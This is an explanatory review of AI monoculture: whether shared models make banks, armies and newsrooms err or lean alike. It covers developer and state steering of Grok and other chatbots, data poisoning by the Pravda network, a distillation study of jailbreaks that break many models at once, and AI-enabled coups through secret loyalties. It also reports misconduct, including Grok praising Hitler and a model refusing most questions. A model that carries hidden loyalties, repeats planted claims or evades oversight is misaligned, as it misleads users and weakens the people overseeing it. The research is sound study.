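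Europe has already lost access to important AI models once, for legal rather than technical reasons. In June 2026 the provider of two advanced models suspended access to both after a US export-control directive covered them. Lagarde described this as an abrupt cut-off for Europe. Access to one model returned weeks later, but the other remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

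## The view that people, not an emergent consensus, would do the steering

If many institutions rely on the same model, whoever trains it, writes its instructions or publishes the text it reads can influence all of them without persuading each in turn. People who hold this view accept that banks, armies and newsrooms could all shift in the same direction, but they expect somebody to have chosen that direction.

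It is hard to explain what would bring a self-governing consensus's decisions back in line after a disturbance. A person with a goal and access to the model can do this. In 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In this case a person made the correction, though to a chatbot's answers and not yet to an institution's decisions.

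Human judgement also protects less against deliberate bias than against shared random errors. Giving a model only half weight removes three-quarters of the risk floor, but someone who shifts the model's estimates by ten points still shifts the institution's estimates by five.

### What developers control

Developers choose the text a model learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much this choice can matter. They trained copies of Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. Almost 80% of the time, a copy trained on 6,400 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did. Other state-controlled news on the same topics, and ordinary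 web text, had weaker effects in the same direction.

Developers often gather text in bulk, so they inherit the choices of whoever published most of it. In the Chinese part of one widely used open collection, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents to state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because the wording had spread across the web. Messing, a member of the team, later reported that newer models complete state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the commercial models the team tested in 2023 and 2024.

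Developers can also filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including a large pro-Russian network, from its training data.

After this first stage of training, developers train models to follow rules of conduct. These rules can have unintended effects. Google, for example, suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures.

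A company can change a model's system prompt, the text placed before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, more easily than it can retrain the model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates in 2025. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version that ran without these instructions gave answers close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the instructions are the likely cause of the slant.

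The instructions changed Grok's behaviour quickly but imprecisely. In early July xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. That month xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. An instruction like that could affect how a model summarises almost any news story.

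### What governments and propagandists can do

Governments can write rules for models they don't own. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The American order applies only to government purchases, so a company can still sell a different model to everyone else.

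The effect of such rules is hard to isolate. A researcher writing in the Kyiv Independent asked six models about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. Alice seems fitted to the Russian state's wishes, but the test was small and can't separate the effect of legal pressure from that of training data or the company's own caution. Waight and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which no Chinese regulator controlled, also gave substantially more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, so a gap between languages is weak evidence of a government order.

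Outsiders who control neither a model nor the law can still publish material for the model to absorb. Data poisoning means deliberately adding misleading material to a model's training data so that the model repeats it. Many chatbots also search the web, so planted pages can reach their answers without any training. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, over 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more for AI models than for human readers.

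Estimates of its success vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* examined 416 answers from four chatbots and found that only 5% supported Kremlin disinformation. The paper argued that NewsGuard had used obscure questions and had counted some answers as repeating a false claim when they flagged it as disinformation. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models. Fewer than 10% of the nearly 90,000 answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from those narratives.

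Yet GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported a rate of about 70% for two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Much of the difference comes from its questions, which concerned "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, such as the supposed capture of a particular Ukrainian village. The models also often repeated claims without endorsing them. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%.

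Planted material therefore seems to work best where few other sources cover the same subject. Shipping companies and news agencies would soon contradict a false story about a major strait, so an oil trader who asks about the strait has more protection than an intelligence analyst who asks about an obscure village.

### Breaking many models with one attack

An attacker might not need to influence each model separately. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) scores a pool of models by finding the smallest number of altered inputs that together break a chosen share of the pool, then dividing by the number of models. In a pool of eight, the score is 1/8 if one input breaks every model and 1 if each model needs its own input.

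The usual measures can miss this difference. The models in two pools might be equally easy to break one at a time, even if one attack is enough to break the first pool and the second requires eight.

The researchers tested what happens when models learn from a shared teacher. In distillation, developers train a model on another model's outputs, often to get some of its abilities cheaply. The team distilled pools of open models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they searched for attacks that would make the models comply with harmful requests. The average number of attacks needed to break every model fell both times:

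| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly from one family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Models from different companies can thus share weaknesses through a common teacher. Part of the fall may be due to the individual models being weaker, but in a separate pool of ten small models, the shared measure fell by 15.0% while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. These figures are estimates because the true minimum is computationally intractable to find for large models.

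The attackers in these experiments had full access to the models' internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial systems. They were also only trying to make models break a safety rule once. Someone who wanted to steer a market would have to keep many models biased in a chosen direction, which may be much harder. That task is closer to simulations in which researchers feed trading agents false commentary or plant small committed groups that overturn a convention.

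### Power in a few hands

The most ambitious version of this view concerns the control of states. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about soldiers and officials losing the power to refuse, but they think this loss could leave nobody in charge, while Davidson and colleagues expect a small group to benefit.

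They describe three routes. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI systems loyal to one person. Developers could build in secret loyalties that ordinary testing fails to reveal. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion or hacking before anyone else had comparable systems.

Secret loyalty would be the hardest to tell apart from an emergent consensus. If banks, ministries and armed forces all used a model with the same hidden preference, observers could again mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A compromised model that helped build its successors could pass the preference on to them. The argument depends on AI capable enough to replace people in critical jobs and on conspirators who can evade detection. Davidson and colleagues propose audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI to help with a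 power grab, and wider access to powerful systems.

### Outputs, rivals and exposure

Even a person who fully controls a model's answers may control few decisions. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that Grok's public replies on X, Musk's social network, had a median of 44 views, so a typical reply reached few people. Control over how posts are ranked could matter more, because ranking affects what people see even when they ask nothing. Musk said in May 2025 that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace X's recommendation algorithm, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

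Rival models can also push in opposite directions. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time when it chose between the main parties, while Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. If half of a population asked each model and every answer named a main-party candidate, about 53% of the recommendations would be for Democrats. If four-fifths asked GPT, about 80% would be. Opposing leans cancel out only when neither side dominates the market, and even then they may leave people more divided.

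These answers came through the developer API, but the consumer apps refused to answer the same question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information.

Crude tampering rarely stays secret. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that in February 2025, users discovered an instruction that had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. On May 14, an unauthorised change led Grok to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI disabled it and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to IT-Online.

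But the known cases of tampering are only those that somebody caught, and a gradual change in training leaves no odd remark for users to share. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed significantly between a version tested in February 2026 and one tested in July. The change disappeared from the average if the analysis counted refusals as neutral answers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change, and they can no longer query the older version to investigate. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model's answers have shifted by more than their usual random variation. The test could catch subtler changes but would not reveal their cause.

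### Telling an authored consensus from an emergent one

A consensus among AI models is authored if the models would have agreed on something else had a particular person or group chosen differently. It is emergent if they would have reached the same agreement whatever any one person or group wanted. A consensus can be authored even if its author did not mean to influence the models.

The most direct test is to remove the suspected influence. The version of Grok without xAI's political instructions provided one such test. GDI tried something similar by blocking 191 websites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers before the block and in one after it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly changed. The sample was too small to show whether blocking helped.

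Investigators can also look at which questions produce slanted answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argued that if planting had worked, references to the Pravda network would appear in answers to many kinds of question. But almost all of the 34 references came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers concluded that missing information explained the references better than manipulation did. Their evidence can't rule out that both were involved, because a propagandist may invent a topic precisely so that nobody else has covered it.

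If a company orders a slant, it should appear in that company's products and not in its rivals'. A slant that appears in every company's products suggests a shared source, but people may have written that source. Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They believe that the states' influence on models has so far been unintentional. The governments wrote for their own citizens, and AI companies later collected the text. If models agreed as a result, they would be repeating views that governments had written.

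It is difficult to tell why Grok leaned Republican in Convovo's election test. The cause could have been its training, the websites it found or instructions. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, which suggests that its searches mattered. The researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

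In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. If that account is right, different posts from Musk would have led to different answers, even though nobody had told Grok to follow them. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its answers on its own independent analysis.

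## The view that institutions stay diverse or gain from agreement

Sceptics doubt that similar models will produce much consensus. Some think shared algorithms do less harm than critics suppose. Others think banks, armies and newsrooms will keep disagreeing whatever models they buy, because a model is only one input to their decisions.

Hedden and Raghavan make the first case, mostly about hiring. Raghavan also helped to identify the danger, as co-author of the theorem in which two firms end up worse off by sharing an algorithm.

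### The same number of losers

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the best-known complaint about monoculture, which is that a person whom the shared algorithm rejects has nowhere else to go. They reply that this overlooks the fact that the jobs still get filled. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom the first firm passes over may be its runner-up, and the second firm will then hire that person because it uses the same ranking.

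Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal apply to two firms that each hire one person. Nobody knows anything about the firms' ranking algorithms, so the six possible rankings are equally likely. If both firms use the same ranking, Cal misses out only when Cal comes last, which happens in two of the six.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. Cal misses out when the first firm ranks Ann or Ben first and the second firm ranks the other of those two above Cal. The first condition holds in four of six rankings and the second in three of six, so Cal misses out in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs. This is a one-third chance, the same as when the firms share an algorithm.

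Separate algorithms can shut out a candidate whom none of them rates badly. If 90 firms each hire a different favourite, a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job. Separate algorithms are therefore not necessarily safer than a shared one, even though two algorithms are less likely to both be biased against a given candidate than one is.

The odds are equal only if we don't know how the available algorithms rank groups. A monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, while a polyculture is more likely to do so if none does, because it can exclude a group by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to think one situation is more realistic than the other.

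Separate algorithms don't guarantee people a fresh chance each year, either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates Ann, Ben, Cal, another ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann, and each hires its first choice. Ann and Cal get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ann and Cal get the jobs again, and Ben misses out twice.

Data from real employers somewhat weaken this defence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) tracked the same applicants across several companies that screened them with models from the vendor pymetrics. Where two companies used the same model, rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to keep their chance of being rejected by every company below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the companies decided independently. A screening model doesn't change how many vacancies a company has, so the number of people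 who miss out may stay the same, but the finding shows that sharing models can make some people's search much harder.

Counting how many people lose also leaves out what kinds of people can win. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) imagine a society that values only warriors and uses one contest at age sixteen to decide who becomes one. Even a perfectly fair contest would offer nothing to someone talented at writing or craft. They want more routes to success and several ways to assess people for each, because relying on a single test magnifies its oversights. Hedden and Raghavan's arithmetic doesn't answer this objection, though they point out that a good shared algorithm would account for changes such as new qualifications.

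### Combining what different algorithms know

Hedden and Raghavan concede to the critics that when each firm makes its own estimate of a candidate, the firms together know more than any one of them. But a single algorithm could use all of that knowledge. For example, an ensemble can combine several algorithms into one by averaging their scores.

They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms did worst when they shared one ordinary algorithm, better when each had its own, and slightly better still when they shared an ensemble that averaged all their estimates. With ten firms, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16 for every firm, while firms working separately each base their decisions on a single estimate.

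Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such a system is feasible. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another reads their social media, and a central designer may decide that collecting both isn't worth it. To reproduce the variety of hiring managers' opinions, the designer would have to ask them all, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. The gain also shrinks when the members make the same mistakes, as the nine LLMs that Kohli tested often did.

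An ensemble does not remove a bias that all its members share. It is a good way to reduce random errors, but it gives everyone the same assessment, which is what people who fear a consensus object to.

Hedden and Raghavan consider another objection perhaps the most compelling. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile, a platform may stop showing it and never learn that the candidate was good. More generally, suppose people choose repeatedly between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. After an unlucky start, they can abandon the better option permanently because they stop collecting the evidence that would correct them.

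Several groups that keep separate records are safer than a single group. If each independently has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option, the chance that three groups all do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%. As long as one group settles on the better option, someone who compares all the records will eventually see which option is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, separate groups identify the better option more often than a single group does.

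A false consensus could sustain itself because people who believe it never try the alternative. Hedden and Raghavan reply that companies such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some less certain results to learn from them. A small share of users who ignore the recommendations may also supply enough evidence for everyone. This is reassuring when a bad recommendation only wastes someone's evening, but a defence ministry that thinks only a large deployment is deterring an attack can't easily withdraw it now and then to check.

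### When it pays to disagree

Competition gives firms a reason to seek information that their rivals lack. If every employer uses the same ranking, a firm that can spot good candidates whom it ranks too low will face little competition for them. Hedden and Raghavan infer that a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. Drug companies have a similar reason to differ, because only one firm can patent a given compound and they have little to gain by all pursuing the one that a shared model ranks first.

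*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that if each firm in such a market chooses the source of advice that suits it best, the people hired are worth, in total, at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and any number of sources, some shared and some private. (Jon Kleinberg, not Robert, co-wrote the 2021 theorem.)

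The proof takes the person each firm would hire under the best arrangement and asks whether that person is still available when the firm's turn comes. There are two cases:

- At least half of the total value lies in people whom earlier firms have already hired. The actual hires are then worth at least half of the best total.
- More than half lies in people who are still available. If any one firm switched to the advice it would use under the best arrangement, it would on average do at least as well as hiring its person whenever that person was available. Added up across firms, these hires would be worth more than half of the best total. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

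Half is the worst case, and the losses in the earlier hiring examples were far smaller. But the guarantee assumes that advice is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If bias makes the right order half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee falls from a half to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A shared leaning is a bias of this kind, so the guarantee is weakest in the case that worries people about a consensus.

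Competition also produces variety only when breaking away pays, which it doesn't in the trap that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

### Markets, wars and news

These arguments assume that, in hiring, the number of jobs is roughly fixed and two firms can't hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan think lending and college admissions are similar, because lenders have limited money to lend and colleges have limited places. They accept that film awards are different, because one actor could win everything if every jury used the same ranking. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

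The number of losers in a financial panic or a war is not fixed. A frightened bank that turns down one borrower does not have to lend to another, because it can keep its cash. Herding among funds can ruin firms that would otherwise have survived.

Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of making a ruinous mistake. On average one bank fails, whether or not they share a model. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they share a model and always make the same mistake. Applicants competing for a fixed number of jobs can't all lose at once in this way, because some of them fill the jobs.

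Sharing a system can also make a disaster less likely if one mistake is enough to cause it. Suppose five governments have independent warning systems, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year. The chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9%. If all five use the same system, it is 1%. But they would then all receive the false alarm together, and two rivals who both expect an attack may be more dangerous than one. Whether a shared system makes war more likely therefore depends partly on whether a single mistaken government could start a war.

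Institutions also differ in how they reward disagreement. A drug company gains if its rivals all pursue the wrong compound, and a trader can profit by buying a bond that others have wrongly sold. But in the example of the ten banks, a lone dissenter lost money despite judging the company correctly. Armies fight few major wars, so they may rely on a bad model for years before anything exposes it.

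News organisations fall somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan expect award ceremonies to seek different winners, because if viewers knew that every ceremony would pick the same winners, they would watch only the first. Newspapers have a similar reason to differ, but they could still all print the same error on the same day.

### Institutions are more than their models

Other sceptics start from how organisations work. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is best understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. They compare models to writing and print, which pass information on, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense it. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without knowing about it.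 A model similarly condenses a vast amount of text, and each of these summaries leaves something out.

On this account, AI models join a society that already has many ways of summarising the world. A bank that uses an LLM still watches prices, follows accounting rules and answers to regulators. A harmful consensus is still possible. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability that led to the 2008 crisis was building.

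They leave open whether models will make societies more uniform or more divided. Models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data, which could favour uniformity. But people could build models with different perspectives and have them debate one another. They also do not expect safeguards to appear by themselves. Editors, libel laws and deposit insurance helped limit the harm from earlier technologies, but only because people worked to establish them.

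Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models are not intelligent agents. Either way, organisations now set models up to act, and these models can act on a mistake they share with other models before any editor or supervisor sees it.

Farrell and Shalizi extend the comparison with bureaucracy in *AI as Social Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that orders from the top only partly coordinate a large organisation. Officials also constantly adjust to one another, and rival departments watch each other. If the US Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, the Navy, which also has planes, may have the knowledge and the motive to warn its friends in Congress. The Navy would still have that motive if both services used the same AI model, but it couldn't warn anyone about a flaw that the model missed.

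Officials can also manipulate a model. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic statistics, the officials found ways to improve the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar games if leaders rely on reports written by LLMs. The same model can also give very different answers when people word their questions differently. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with LLMs will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope.

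But they also see how a model could make officials think more alike. A senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Such a tool could give many people the same interpretation of the strategy and the same blind spots. Farrell and Shalizi point to a disaster long before LLMs, in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and over 30 million people starved.

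Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fuller version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The large gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

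Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten or private. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for this reason, since each organisation may have to learn for itself how to use it. This knowledge is also a reason to expect differences between organisations to persist. Two banks can ask the same model about the same borrower and get different answers if one has ten years of payment records and the other has only a public balance sheet.

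Slow change gives people time to notice problems, but it can still end in uniformity. Banks that start with different records may later buy the same data and feed it into the same model. Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions an important source of stability, but they also say that institutions need serious reform.

### When agreement helps

Agreement on facts is useful. If a navy has reopened a strait, traders, editors and intelligence analysts should all believe it as soon as possible. A common language also helps. The US armed services use terms so differently that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise them. Farrell and Shalizi think LLMs are extremely good at translating between such vocabularies. But they warn that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the services operate, which a smooth translation could hide.

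Sharing an algorithm can also make its faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to detect when outcomes depend on one ranking than when they result from many algorithms interacting. One correction could then improve decisions wherever the algorithm is used. But someone has to be able to inspect the algorithm, and outsiders often can't if the model is commercial.

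### Evidence that would count against this view

These sceptics expect institutions to differ even when their AI models don't, so evidence that the models are very similar would not be enough to refute them. A better test would compare institutions' decisions before and after they adopt the same model. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of "natural experiments" involving moves towards or away from monoculture. Suppose several banks adopted one model at different times, and each bank's decisions became more like the others' only after it did so. That would suggest that private information and rivalry do little to keep banks' decisions different. The evidence against the sceptics would be stronger if the decisions stayed alike even though the banks kept their own staff and data.

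The argument from a fixed number of losers would fail for lending if banks approved fewer loans in total after adopting a shared model, and changes in the economy or their borrowers didn't explain the drop. The argument from competition would fail if institutions that acted against the shared assessment kept losing money even when their own judgement was more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If AI did outperform them by a wide margin, analysts would have good reason to defer to it, and ministries would have less reason to pay for independent judgement.

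Sceptics also expect rivals and events to expose mistakes. They would struggle most to explain a case in which institutions had clear evidence that a shared assessment was wrong, and some stood to profit from acting on that evidence, but all of them returned to the assessment.

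## How alike AI models' errors are, and whether people absorb them

Similar models could steer institutions only if they made the same mistakes and people acted on those mistakes. Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of LLMs and found a great deal of overlap, but they disagree about how much of it comes from the models themselves. There is much less evidence on whether people absorb the errors.

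### Wrong in the same way

One way to compare errors is to give two models the same multiple-choice questions, keep only the questions that both get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues did this with results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Rate if models picked wrong answers at random |
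|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate on Helm is one in three because each question has three wrong answers. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin. Of the people who get it wrong, three-quarters might pick Sydney, with the rest split evenly between Perth and Darwin. Two of these people, answering independently, would give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time. Tempting answers could therefore explain much of the 60% agreement on Helm, even if the models had no flaw in common.

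Shared mistakes limit what an organisation gains by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

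Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 models were equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent ones. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, as they would if they shared a leaning. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families, so an organisation would have gained little by choosing models from different families.

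Kim and colleagues found that two models on Hugging Face gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same basic architecture (by 7.6 points). Agreement on wrong answers also rose with accuracy. On Helm, the study's regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

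A buyer can't always tell in advance which models make similar errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, and about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure unfair exclusion. In another simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

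### Similarity and capability

If better models make more similar mistakes, progress in AI could make monoculture worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of similarity to test whether they do. The measure adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often by chance, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, to distinguish a slight preference from near certainty.

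The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the results. If one model gives A and B probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.

2. Work out how much two unrelated models of the same quality would agree. Suppose each gives the right answer an average probability of 70%, and each question has three wrong answers. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.52.

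3. Divide the extra agreement by the most there could have been:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the observed agreement is 0.64, the similarity is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. A score of zero means the models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same quality, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

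More similar errors don't necessarily raise the risk floor, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose models improve from 70% to 90% accuracy. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the variance falls from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Even if the correlation between models doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, the floor, which is the correlation times the variance, would fall from 0.063 to 0.054.

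Similarity can also make one model a poor judge of another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers, the graders tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, the largest of three Qwen models judged 71% of the smallest one's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A bank that uses a second model to check the first may therefore approve mistakes that both would make.

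Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 of this year's leading models. All 15 were wrong on 6 of 200 hard questions and on 16 of 480 questions from tests that top models have nearly mastered, about 3% of each set. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer of these shared failures. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each provider.

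The effective number of independent models describes their average error well but can understate the chance that they all fail together. The same problem arises with bundles of loans, where an average correlation can understate the chance that many borrowers default together. The estimates rest on few cases, though, and a question with a faulty answer key would make every good model look wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test questions with known answers. Models that make the same mistakes in a law exam might still differ when they trade shares or advise a government in a simulated nuclear crisis.

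### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models can get the same questions wrong because they share a flaw or because the questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that studies of LLMs have often failed to separate these explanations. Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

Suppose a test is half easy and half hard. Two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. But the true rate is 90.5% on the easy half and 50.5% on the hard half, which averages 70.5%. The extra 12.5 points look like monoculture, even though the two models' results are independent within each half.

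Jo and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate student ability and question difficulty at the same time. They treated each answer option as a separate item to also account for tempting wrong answers. They then measured whether models still agreed more than their abilities and the difficulty of the items would predict.

On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Some excess agreement remained on Hugging Face, where the models formed two clusters that seemed to match who had developed them rather than which subjects they were good at. The researchers concluded that the Hugging Face models show some monoculture.

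The result on Helm is harder to interpret, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, although they probably had much in common. If every OpenAI model misses a question because of a flaw in their shared training data, the method counts the question as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, OpenAI's models again appeared similar.

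If all the models in a study share a flaw, correcting for difficulty can hide the similarity the study is trying to measure. The Helm models may be largely independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the correction hides their similarity. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines for good theoretical reasons and checking whether the conclusion holds when the baseline changes.

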